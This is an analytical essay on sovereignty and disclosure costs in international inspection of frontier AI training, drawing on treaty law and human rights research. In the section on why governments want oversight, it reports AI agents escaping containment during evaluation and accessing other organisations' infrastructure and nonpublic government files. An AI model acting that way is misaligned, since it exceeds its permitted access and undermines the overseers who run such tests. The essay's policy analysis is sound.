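# Sovereignty Costs and State Participation in International Inspection of AI Development

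## International monitoring bodies and the AI work they might inspect

An international monitoring body gathers information on whether its member states keep their commitments. Such bodies exist for human rights, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed another for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In spring of that year, three founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed their proposal, but within a year the search for a single global institution had faded and many expected a patchwork instead.

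Suppose that a domestic firm trains its best model in a data centre, and a monitoring body asks the member government to admit a team of foreign inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple visit, in which inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody could move the declared chips elsewhere unnoticed. More ambitious visits would examine what the chips have been computing. If the government agrees, it lets outsiders check on an industry it may regard as a matter of national security, under rules it cannot change alone, and it risks something the inspectors see reaching a rival. If it refuses, it keeps its freedom and its secrets, but it can hardly ask its rivals to open their own data centres, and it has to rely on spying and public statements to learn what happens inside them.

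As of December 2026, no global body is known to have the right to inspect AI training, and the latest proposals assume that one would still have to be created. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new institution that would verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed the call. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for "independent and credible oversight" in a speech quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Both appeals came after 29 countries had signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported in July.

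### How a state gives its consent and takes it back

Inspectors need the consent of the state whose territory they enter, even if other governments have agreed to the inspection. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), negotiated in 1968 and 1969, sets out the general rules of consent. Under its Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that is not a party to it unless that state agrees.

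States usually join a treaty in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, which makes the treaty binding on that state. (Signature alone is enough if the negotiators agree to that.) Many constitutions require a legislative vote before ratification, and the gap between the two steps can last for years. During that time the signatory does not have to admit inspectors, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed an AI inspection treaty and then moved its largest stock of chips to a hidden site would struggle to show that it had met this obligation.

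Once the treaty is in force, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from citing its domestic law as an excuse for not performing it. This rule matters more for AI than for missiles. A missile factory usually belongs to the state or works to its order, whereas a data centre may belong to a company with property rights and trade secrets, so a government that ratifies has to pass whatever law it needs to give inspectors access. Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty also covers a member's whole territory, so it would ordinarily apply to foreign-owned data centres there.

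A state joining a treaty can enter a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state. It might, for instance, try to exempt data centres that its armed forces use. The treaty may forbid reservations, and a state may not enter one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a state excludes a provision for itself, the other parties may exclude it in their dealings with that state. When a treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation normally has to accept the reservation, so an AI inspectorate could turn down a state that wanted to join without agreeing to inspections.

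Negotiators can also put the parts that governments dislike in an optional protocol, a separate treaty attached to the main one, which members of the main treaty may join or ignore. Human rights treaties have them for individual complaints and for prison visits. An optional protocol makes the main treaty easier to join, but it also lets the governments with the most to hide avoid the monitoring.

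Requiring each state's consent also makes a treaty's rules hard to update. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a member that declines it, so some members could end up under the new rules and others under the old. That would be awkward for an AI inspectorate, because the field's equipment changes every year.

A state that wants to leave a treaty must follow the treaty's withdrawal terms. If there are none, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, estimates that the compute, or processing power, used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that pace, it would quadruple during a twelve-month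 notice period. A departing state ordinarily has to leave the whole treaty, which is another advantage of putting inspection in a protocol. A member that shuts inspectors out without leaving may commit a material breach, and Article 60 then lets the other parties, if they are unanimous, suspend or end the treaty in their relations with it.

### From self-reports to resident inspectors

A state may agree to monitoring that involves only self-reporting, in which the government decides which facts to send and how to present them. AI regulation already uses self-reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to document and report what their systems can do, but adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

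In expert review, a committee of independent experts compares the government's report with other evidence, questions the officials who wrote it and publishes its conclusions. The committees that monitor the UN's human rights treaties, known as treaty bodies, work this way. A complaints procedure goes further because the government doesn't choose the subject. A private person or another state alleges a particular violation, and the body gives its opinion on that case. None of the methods described so far requires outsiders to enter the country.

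In an inspection, outsiders gain access to a site, its equipment or its records. On routine visits, inspectors go to sites the state has declared, usually on an expected schedule, and compare what they find with the declaration. A state with an undeclared site can still pass every routine visit. Short-notice inspections address this kind of cheating because the inspectors choose the site and arrive before the host has had time to clear it. Inspection is one part of verification, the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Verification also includes methods that don't require a visit, such as protected channels for whistleblowers or devices that report on a chip's activity remotely.

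Inspectors can also live beside the site they monitor. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, over thirteen years beginning in the Cold War. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. This is close to the most that an inspection can intrude on another country's territory. But the inspectors worked at the gate, and watching trucks leave need not reveal much about how the missiles inside were built.

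### What a training run is, and who owns the parts

Inspectors can monitor a missile factory from its gate because missiles are large and have to leave by road. An AI data centre produces trained models, which are sets of files that take up little physical space and don't have to leave by road. The files contain the model's weights, a very long list of numbers learned during a training run. In that run, chips repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Later runs adjust the weights further, for example to make the model better at following instructions. Anyone who copies the files has the model without having paid for the training. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's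 control.

The machinery is much harder to move. Thousands of chips have to exchange their adjustments over very fast connections, so there is a strong reason to keep them close together. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres as long as nobody restricts them, but they do not expect this to continue under a ban. A state that wanted to cheat could spread a run over many smaller sites, a technique known as distributed training, and inspectors might then have to watch data centres that look too small to matter.

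Several companies usually have a stake in one training run. Chatham House, a London policy institute, divides the industry into firms that build models, such as OpenAI and Google; firms that produce chips, such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC; and cloud providers that supply the infrastructure, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer may therefore hold the weights while someone else owns the chips and the building. Turner (2026) reports in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy or lease computing capacity and infrastructure.

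An inspectorate may need consent from more than one country. If a developer based in one country rents chips in a second, the second country's consent gets inspectors into the building, but the staff, the records and another copy of the weights may all be in the first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in other jurisdictions to escape checks that depend on where the hardware is. The problem is somewhat simpler because few countries are home to these companies. Chatham House finds them overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two could be widely ratified and still miss most of the work.

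### Why a government would want to know about a run abroad

One reason is self-protection, since an AI system can cause trouble in another country before its developer has released it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update stresses that these incidents occurred during testing, so a government that waits for a product launch to pay attention will sometimes be late. Because the models had already been trained, the incidents most directly support outside scrutiny of testing. The case for scrutinizing training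 is that it comes earlier, when a developer can still change course and there are no finished weights to steal.

Rivalry between states is another reason for inspection. Major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board fears an arms race. A government that cannot see what its rival is training may assume the worst and speed up its own programme. If the two have agreed on a limit, each will want to know that the other is keeping to it, and an assurance from the other's own ministry will not be enough.

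### Control and secrets

The government with the data centre has two separate reasons to hesitate: worry about intrusion into its domestic affairs and worry about the security of AI systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts both under one label, the "transparency-security tradeoff", when it discusses resistance to verification.

The sovereignty cost of joining an international body is the control a state gives up over its own policy, territory or institutions. Governments use this control over AI firms. According to Biometric Update, a US government directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A treaty with rules on such matters might require a government to act when it would rather not, or to hold back when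 it wants to act.

The disclosure cost is the harm a state or firm suffers when inspectors learn more than whether it kept the rule. An inspector checking that a run stayed below some limit may also learn how the firm arranges its chips, which training methods it favours or how far its work has progressed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous third-party checks on developers with deep outside access, accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

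Either cost can be high while the other is low. A complaints procedure lets outsiders judge a government's decisions but may reveal almost nothing a rival could use. A team that only counts chips has no say over policy but learns roughly how much computing capacity the country has. Chatham House gives different reasons why the United States and China avoid enforceable agreements, and these roughly correspond to the two costs. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. A body that issued only advisory findings would partly address the American objection but not the Chinese one.

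A state that leaves a treaty regains its freedom of policy when the notice period expires, but inspectors keep what they have learned. Exit clauses therefore reduce the sovereignty cost somewhat but do almost nothing about the disclosure cost, which has to be controlled by limiting what inspectors may see, record and pass on. The two costs can also fall on different people, since the government ratifies the treaty but the secrets very often belong to a private company. Whether a state accepts inspection will depend on how large each cost is, who at home bears it, and what the government expects in return, which for a frontier AI power would have to include inspection of its rival's data centres.

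## What counts as a sovereignty cost and how it is measured

Scholars have written about "sovereignty costs" for about three decades, with different meanings. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008) traces what seems to be the earliest use to a 1994 article that discussed the Marshall Plan. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik used the phrase for a government's surrender of discretion over its own policy. The same year the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used it much more broadly. In the mildest case they include, a state gets a different outcome on some issue than it would have chosen. In a more serious case it loses authority over decisions in a whole field, and in the most serious the agreement encroaches on sovereignty itself.

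Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be highest where an agreement lets outsiders interfere in a state's relationship with its citizens or territory. A tariff agreement limits what a government does at its border, whereas a human rights committee may judge how it treats prisoners in its jails. The sovereignty cost of AI inspection would probably be near the high end, because foreign inspectors would enter a company's building on the state's territory and check work the government may want to regulate itself.

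### Obligation, precision and delegation

According to Abbott and Snidal, the cost also rises with three features of the agreement: obligation, precision and delegation. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines these features. Obligation means a rule legally binds the state, so that others can judge its conduct under international law. Precision means the rule is unambiguous about what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means third parties have authority to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

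Each feature limits a government's freedom in a different way. Once a rule is binding, a government can't depart from it without breaking the law. If the rule is also precise, the government has less room to argue that it allows whatever the government wants to do. Delegation gives a third party the final decision on whether the government complied. Governments often choose softer agreements, which are weak on one or more of these features, partly because they infringe less on sovereignty.

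The features can vary independently. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West commitments on security and cooperation, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The Genocide Convention lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, and Hathaway notes that many of the states that ratified it entered reservations against this provision. They accepted the ban on genocide but not the court's jurisdiction, which is fairly good evidence that governments regard delegation as a cost in its own right.

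Precision is less straightforward than the other two, because a vague rule leaves more for a strong court or inspectorate to decide. Abbott and colleagues regard many agreements that combine loose rules with strong delegation as virtually equal to the most legalised ones. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were mostly imprecise, and the European courts, the Commission and the Council built an extensive body of law on them over time. Similarly, an AI treaty that required inspectors to look for "dangerous" training runs might take more control away from a government than one that set a limit on compute, since the inspectors would decide what counted as dangerous.

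Hathaway thinks Abbott and Snidal's definition is too broad because, taken literally, it counts any event that changes an outcome as a sovereignty cost. She prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, and concludes that an agreement without delegation probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost. But her definition seems too narrow for arms control. The 1963 treaty took away a government's freedom to test weapons in the atmosphere, a loss that would hardly count under her definition.

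### Ten questions, one point each

Abbott and colleagues warned that nobody could fully measure the three features. In *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013) made what they call a first cut at the task. They studied which governments join demanding institutions, and found that countries in transition to democracy do. For this they needed a score that applied to both treaties and organisations. The only earlier measure they knew of, by Wade Cole, covered three UN treaties.

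Their sample contains 57 intergovernmental organisations and 36 UN treaties from 1945 to 2000. To find the organisations, they read the stated aims of every body in an international yearbook and kept the bodies with any human rights programme. The sample therefore includes organisations with other main purposes, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The sample excludes bodies made up largely of private members and bodies whose seats rotate among states, because the study concerns institutions that governments actively decide to join.

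They then asked ten yes-or-no questions about each institution and counted the yeses to get a score from 0 to 10. The table applies the questions to three of their examples: the League of Arab States, the UN convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW), and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

| Heading | Question | League of Arab States | CEDAW | OSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
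| Precision | Are human rights its only concern? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | Does it have a formal body for human rights? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | Do its human rights rules refer to specific law? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation | Does it have formal reporting on human rights? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegation | Does it hold annual meetings on human rights? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegation | Can it call ad hoc meetings on them? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
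| Delegation | Does it formally consult non-governmental organisations? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obligation | Does it have a built-in enforcement mechanism? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obligation | Must a state meet a human rights standard to join? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obligation | Must a state meet a democracy standard to join? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The League earns its two points for a permanent human rights committee and for its ability to call emergency meetings. It pledges to uphold human rights but barely specifies which rights or laws. CEDAW deals only with human rights and has its own committee, which meets often, can hold extra meetings, hears from non-governmental organisations and receives members' reports on how they have carried out the convention. CEDAW gets no points for enforcement, and states don't have to meet any standard before joining.

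The OSCE misses the first point because it is a general security organisation, but it gets almost all the others. It publishes human rights reports on its members, holds several meetings a year on the subject, makes membership depend on a state's human rights conduct and has political means of enforcement. It also requires members to act consistently with the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and any UN covenants they have signed, which earns it the point for specific law.

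A state can raise its own score by accepting an optional power. Hafner-Burton and colleagues add one point in the year a state accepts CEDAW's first optional protocol, which lets the convention's committee consider complaints from individuals and groups. A state that joined the convention and the protocol together would therefore score 7. The same rule applies to the complaints protocol of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and to two optional articles of the Convention against Torture. Hafner-Burton and colleagues score all other optional protocols as separate institutions, because joining one is a separate decision.

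### What the score leaves out

The OSCE outscores CEDAW, which is odd because CEDAW is a binding treaty, while the OSCE grew out of the Helsinki process, whose founding document was explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues ranked international agreements from most to least legalised, giving the most weight to legal obligation, then delegation, then precision. They placed the Helsinki Final Act and one OSCE office, the High Commissioner on National Minorities, near the bottom. This is slightly imperfect evidence against the index, since a document and an office are not the whole organisation. Still, none of the index's three questions under "obligation" is about whether the commitment is legally binding, which is how Abbott and colleagues define the word.

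Another problem with the equal weights is that a court that can rule on violations earns one point, the same as the power to call an extra meeting. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also apply the three headings inconsistently. They discuss a formal human rights body as a form of obligation but score it under precision, and they discuss enforcement as a form of delegation but score it under obligation. This doesn't change the total, but readers shouldn't treat the points under each heading as three separate measurements.

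The scores also describe written rules, so an organisation gets its point for an entry requirement whether or not anyone enforces it. The paper leaves enforcement to later research and acknowledges that a feature that tends to raise costs may not always do so in practice. This approach makes sense because, as Abbott and colleagues explain, if compliance were part of the definition of strong law, nobody could go on to ask whether strong law improves compliance. But a government deciding whether to join wants to know what the body will actually do.

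For AI, the most serious omission is physical access. Four of the questions concern how an institution gathers and discusses information, but none covers whether outsiders may enter a building. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the protocol to the Convention against Torture, which provides for regular visits by independent bodies, as an example of a protocol that can carry higher sovereignty costs than its parent treaty. But the UN adopted that protocol in 2002, so their sample, which ends in 2000, does not include it.

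Adding an eleventh question would not fully solve the problem, because the definition of delegation has the same gap. Abbott and colleagues rate US–Soviet arms control treaties as low on delegation. This makes sense if delegation means giving authority to third parties, since the American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a party to the treaty. A deal in which the United States and China inspected each other's data centres could also rate low on delegation and still be extremely intrusive. The index does not cover the disclosure cost either.

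Converting scores for institutions into scores for countries creates a different difficulty. A country is assigned a cost only in the year it joins an institution, and if it joins several that year, their scores are added together. A country that has belonged to the OSCE for twenty years and joins nothing new therefore scores zero. This method suits a study of joining, but it is a poor measure of the burden a member carries afterwards.

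Adding the scores also combines how many institutions a state joins with how demanding they are. Four organisations like the League of Arab States would count as much as one OSCE. The highest score in the data for one country in one year is 65, which requires at least seven institutions. Some of these memberships are automatic. For example, a state that joins the OSCE also becomes a member of its human rights office. Excluding automatic memberships lowers the highest yearly score to 35.

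Hafner-Burton and colleagues reply that, in their data, a group of undemanding organisations rarely adds up to the score of one demanding organisation. They also report that the summed score correlates at 0.93 with the number of organisations joined. They offer this as reassurance, but it can also be read as a weakness in the measure. Squaring the correlation shows that a simple count of organisations would account for roughly 86 per cent of the variation in the score, which leaves rather little for differences in how demanding the organisations are.

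As a check, the authors repeated their analysis with the average score of the institutions a state joined in a year, then with the highest score, and got nearly identical results. The average is the more convincing test because joining more institutions doesn't in itself raise it, but does tend to raise the highest score. These checks support the findings about who joins. They can't show that the ten questions are the right ones, since every version uses the same answers.

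An index for AI inspectorates would need different questions, including at least whether inspectors may enter a data centre, who chooses which one, and what inspectors may take away. I would also drop the equal weights, since a government plainly gives up more by granting a right to read training records than by granting a right to hold an annual meeting.

### Does a state lose sovereignty it gives away freely?

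Hathaway raises a more basic objection to talk of sovereignty costs. A state comes under a monitoring body's authority only by agreeing to it, and it can usually withdraw that agreement, as members of the World Trade Organization can by leaving. If outside control lasts only as long as the state consents, she argues, delegation is often better understood as an exercise of sovereignty than as a reduction of it. On this view, a government that admits AI inspectors uses its authority just as it would by passing a law to license data centres.

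Hathaway thinks consent leaves some concerns unresolved, because "the state" that consents is whoever controls ratification at the time. In the United States, the president and two-thirds of the Senate can make a treaty without the House of Representatives, which must approve ordinary laws. Leaders can therefore use a treaty to get a policy they could not pass through the normal process. Hathaway cites James Vreeland's finding that governments are more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund when more domestic actors can block legislation. She suggests that the United States could reduce the problem by putting more agreements to a majority vote in both houses.

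A treaty also binds later governments, even those that would never have agreed to it. A party with a weak hold on power may delegate authority abroad in order to constrain its successors. Ordinary laws also outlive the governments that pass them, but a new majority can repeal a law on its own, whereas it usually has to give notice before leaving a treaty and get other members' agreement to change one. The later government has lost some control, even though the state, as a continuing legal person, consented.

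Consent may also fail to cover what a body later does. Hathaway asks what happens when an institution exceeds its original authority, or when a weaker state agrees under pressure from a stronger one. An AI inspectorate that began by counting chips and gradually came to demand training records would raise the first problem. Kumm (2016), in *Sovereignty and the Right to Be Left Alone*, likewise finds that consent weakens concerns about lost self-government without ending them. A government might support a European Union ban on smoking in public places because of the political costs it faces, but one could still fairly ask whether the decision belonged at the European level.

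The two sides are partly talking about different things. Krasner, a political scientist, lists autonomy and mutual recognition as separate principles of the traditional model of sovereignty. Autonomy means that no outside authority operates within a state's borders, while recognition by other states allows it to make treaties. A government that signs an inspection treaty uses its recognition and gives up some of its autonomy. That loss of autonomy is still a cost, even though the government consented to it.

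The size of that cost depends heavily on how easily a later government can leave, but the ten-item index has no question about withdrawal. A body that members could quit at a month's notice would get the same score as an otherwise identical body that they could never leave.

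## Why governments join bodies that constrain them

A government with a weak hold on power may join a treaty to bind its successors, a motive that political scientists call lock-in. Governments may also join a monitoring body to prove that they mean what they say, to win aid or admission to an organisation of richer countries, to satisfy groups at home, or to keep up with their neighbours. Some join because they expect nobody to enforce the rules. These motives would not all lead the same governments to join, so researchers look at who joined, and when, to work out which ones mattered.

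### Lock-in and the European Convention

In 1949 and 1950, western European governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights. It created a commission to investigate complaints and a court whose rulings governments must follow. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Moravcsik asks why any government would want outsiders to judge how it treats its own citizens.

Moravcsik's explanation starts with a democratic government that isn't sure who will hold power after it. If it gives foreign judges a say over basic rights, a later government that wants to jail its opponents has to defy those judges openly, which warns people at home and abroad that democracy is in danger. The present government gives up some discretion, since the judges may also strike down laws it likes. They apply one list of rights to many countries, so they are more likely than domestic judges to override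 local traditions. In Moravcsik's account, a government accepts this sovereignty cost if it gains more from making the political future less uncertain.

New democracies should therefore be the keenest to join. An established democracy gives up about as much discretion but has little to fear from its future governments, so it should accept only optional or rhetorical commitments. It may still want the rules to bind its neighbours, on the theory that democracies are more peaceful. Dictatorships should oppose such bodies altogether.

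Moravcsik tested this on two proposals from the negotiations. One would have obliged every member to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the other would have let individuals file complaints against any member. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) backed both proposals. Belgium, after some hesitation, was the only one of the seven established democracies to back both. The other six were Britain, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Greece and Turkey, which he classes as not yet stable democracies, did not back both either.

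This pattern fits poorly with the theory that great powers force human rights rules on weaker states, and with the theory that long-established democracies persuade others to adopt them. The United States took no part in the talks, and Britain was among the opponents. Moravcsik found no sign of threats or bribes in the records he consulted, and national positions barely changed. Supporters talked mainly about preventing a return to dictatorship. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti had led to an international trial. He also worried about communism, at a time when the French Communist Party had more electoral support than any other French party.

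However, this evidence comes from only fifteen governments and concerns what they wanted the rules to be. The final convention left the court's jurisdiction optional until 1998, so each government could choose whether and when to accept it. Lock-in explains the timing of those choices less well than it explains the bargaining. Hill points out in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* that Italy and France, which had supported a compulsory court, did not accept its jurisdiction until 1973 and 1974. Denmark and the Netherlands had opposed compulsory jurisdiction but accepted it in 1953 and 1954.

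### Signals, rewards and pressure

Whereas lock-in guards against a future government, signalling helps the present one convince people that it is sincere. Any new government can promise to respect human rights, including one that plans to break the promise. Joining a demanding institution is more convincing because membership is a greater burden on a government that intends to abuse its citizens than on one that does not. If membership demands little, both kinds of government join and outsiders cannot tell them apart, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. Like lock-in, signalling therefore predicts that new democracies will seek demanding institutions. Stable democracies have less to gain because few people doubt their intentions.

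Other governments can also reward a state for joining. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that the European Union virtually requires applicants to join various human rights treaties and organisations before it admits them. If rewards explain why states join, those that join should be the ones that want something from existing members, whatever their plans at home.

Signing treaties with weak enforcement seems to bring governments few rewards. Beth Simmons and others see no evidence that authoritarian states gain anything material from signing human rights treaties, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010). Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, cite a study that found the US State Department did not even praise governments for signing the convention.

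Outside pressure can also lead states to join a different body from the one their critics prefer. Beall (2020), in *Trading Sovereignty for Self-Determination*, argues that many states in the global South gave their regional organisations power to enforce human rights so that they could ask Western governments to stay out. In 2017, African states rejected a European proposal to send human rights observers to Burundi during a political crisis. Burundi had already accepted observers from the African Union. On this view, a state may accept one sovereignty cost to avoid a larger one, and it will prefer a body in which it has real influence.

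If domestic pressure leads governments to join, joining should be more common where campaigners can organise and the government has to listen to them. Those conditions hold mostly in democracies, including stable ones that have little other reason to join, but they may also hold in dictatorships with legal opposition parties. Hafner-Burton and colleagues tested for this effect by adding the number of non-governmental organisations active in each country to their statistical model, and found none. This is weak evidence against the motive, because the number of groups is a poor measure of how hard any of them pushed.

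### Imitation

A government may also join because similar governments have done so. In that case, membership should spread largely regardless of how democratic the new members are. Simmons tested whether Moravcsik's findings held for more countries, years and treaties. She found his account of the European negotiations persuasive, but concluded that the strongest influence on commitment more widely was "external socialization rather than democratic lock-in". Socialisation means that governments learn from other states what a respectable state is supposed to do. Its effect is hard to isolate because neighbours also tend to share donors, trading partners and crises, so a cluster of new members in one region doesn't prove that they copied one another.

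Cole (2004), in *Sovereignty Relinquished*, tested a related theory from sociology, that governments endorse prestigious principles without necessarily meaning to follow them. He tracked when over 130 countries joined the two main UN human rights covenants between 1966 and 1999. One covers economic, social and cultural rights. The other covers civil and political rights and has somewhat stricter monitoring and a complaints protocol. During the Cold War, communist states championed economic rights and the West championed civil liberties, so one might expect ideology to determine which countries joined which covenant.

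Cole found that the monitoring and enforcement provisions mattered more than the rights themselves. His results partly supported both the sociological theory and the opposite view, that states join only what they intend to obey. Both can be partly right, because an empty endorsement becomes harder to sustain as monitoring gets stricter. A theory that attributes commitment to a country's civilisation did much worse.

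### Joining anything and joining something demanding

If governments care about monitoring, counting memberships will miss much of what they are choosing. Hafner-Burton and colleagues therefore distinguished the decision to join any human rights institution in a given year from the choice of how demanding those institutions were, measured by a ten-item score. They estimated both at once from 6,157 yearly observations of 173 countries. They classified a country as democratising if, within the previous five years, it had moved from autocracy to a mixed regime, or from either to democracy.

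The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses. Each compares one type of government with a stable autocracy. The model's first stage predicts staying out, so a negative coefficient in the first-stage column means that type of government was more likely to join than a stable autocracy.

| Type of government | Staying out | Sovereignty cost accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising | −0.120 (0.078) | 0.293 (0.079) |
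| Becoming more autocratic | −0.036 (0.084) | −0.045 (0.088) |
| Stable democracy | −0.074 (0.050) | 0.040 (0.050) |
| Stable mixed regime | −0.041 (0.058) | 0.098 (0.050) |

None of the differences in the first column is large enough to distinguish from chance. In the second, democratising countries clearly stand out, and stable mixed regimes are borderline. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that all kinds of government readily join institutions with low sovereignty costs, while democratising ones seek out institutions with high sovereignty costs. Their claim about high-cost institutions has better support. The first stage covers institutions of every cost, so it shows that regimes join at similar rates overall, which is slightly different from showing that they join low-cost institutions at similar rates.

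The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper says that democratising countries choose institutions with roughly double the sovereignty costs of those other countries choose. But in this kind of model a coefficient of 0.293 ordinarily multiplies the expected score by e^0.293, or about 1.34, and the difference in joining rates is too small to bring the total increase to double. An increase of between a third and a half fits the published coefficients better.

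In the paper, countries that received more aid joined institutions with higher sovereignty costs, which suggests that rewards play some part, but the coefficient for democratisation was still 0.224 when the model included aid. Dropping EU members from the sample left that coefficient roughly unchanged. This doesn't rule out the EU's influence, because Poland, Hungary and other countries that hoped to join were not yet members when the data end in 2000. The coefficient for former communist countries was 0.395, higher than the one for democratisation. These countries had almost every motive at once, since they had reason to prevent a return to dictatorship, reassure foreigners and seek membership of the wealthy EU.

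The result is weaker for treaties (0.120) than for organisations (0.283), and the treaty figure is significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level. Countries involved in more military disputes accepted lower sovereignty costs, which is a discouraging sign for any body whose most important members would be rivals.

### Why dictators sign a ban on torture

Many dictatorships have joined the UN Convention against Torture, and those that torture more have been more likely to join. Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), reports that between 1985 and 1996, on one widely used measure, dictatorships with frequent torture ratified at a rate of 5.8 per cent a year, compared with 3.4 per cent for those with occasional torture and zero for those with none.

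This is partly because membership constrains some governments very little. Hathaway argued that joining barely constrains a dictator, since a dictatorship usually has no independent court or opposition party to hold him to the treaty. Far fewer dictatorships accepted the convention's two optional articles on complaints than joined the convention itself. In a summary for general readers, Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse describe the world's autocrats as "actively shopping for cheap talk". But if joining constrained no dictator, those who tortured and those who did not should have joined at about the same rate.

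Vreeland argues that dictatorships with several legal parties both torture more and are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture. Where one party or one man holds all the power, fear keeps most people from dissenting, so the regime needs relatively little torture to keep control. Legal parties make some dissent acceptable, so more people go further than the regime will tolerate and are tortured. These parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and signing a weakly enforced treaty is a small one. Chile under Augusto Pinochet fits this account. He legalised multiple parties in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next.

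Hollyer and Rosendorff think a dictator's signature on the Convention against Torture is a threat to the opposition. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, so a dictator who joins, continues to torture and then loses power is more likely to end up in court. Accepting this risk shows that he is determined to stay in office and will use force to do so. The opposition then reduces its efforts, and the regime lasts longer. A less determined dictator would not take the risk. The signature is a signal, as it is for a new democracy, but it signals that the government does not intend to comply.

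Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the theory on 129 authoritarian regimes from 1985 to 1996, of which 74 never signed. Those that signed were less likely to fall than similar regimes that did not, and there was some evidence that opposition activity declined after they signed. But there may be a simpler reason that signatories lasted longer. A dictator who already feels secure has little reason to fear a trial after leaving office, so he can sign at little risk and then survive for the same reasons he felt secure. The decline in opposition activity is therefore more useful evidence for the theory, but they call it only suggestive.

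Hollyer and Rosendorff also find a gap in Vreeland's argument. If the Convention against Torture doesn't restrain dictators, it is unclear why opposition parties would demand it, and if it does, Vreeland needs to explain how. In his statistics, the link between torture and joining is no longer significant once he controls for opposition parties. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that this happens only when the model also includes many other variables, and that the estimated size of the link hardly shrinks. Torture and opposition parties occur together so often that it may not be possible to separate their effects with these data.

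According to *Divergent Incentives for Dictators*, opposition parties give a dictator a reason to join a treaty, while effective courts give him a reason to hesitate because judges at home might enforce it against him.

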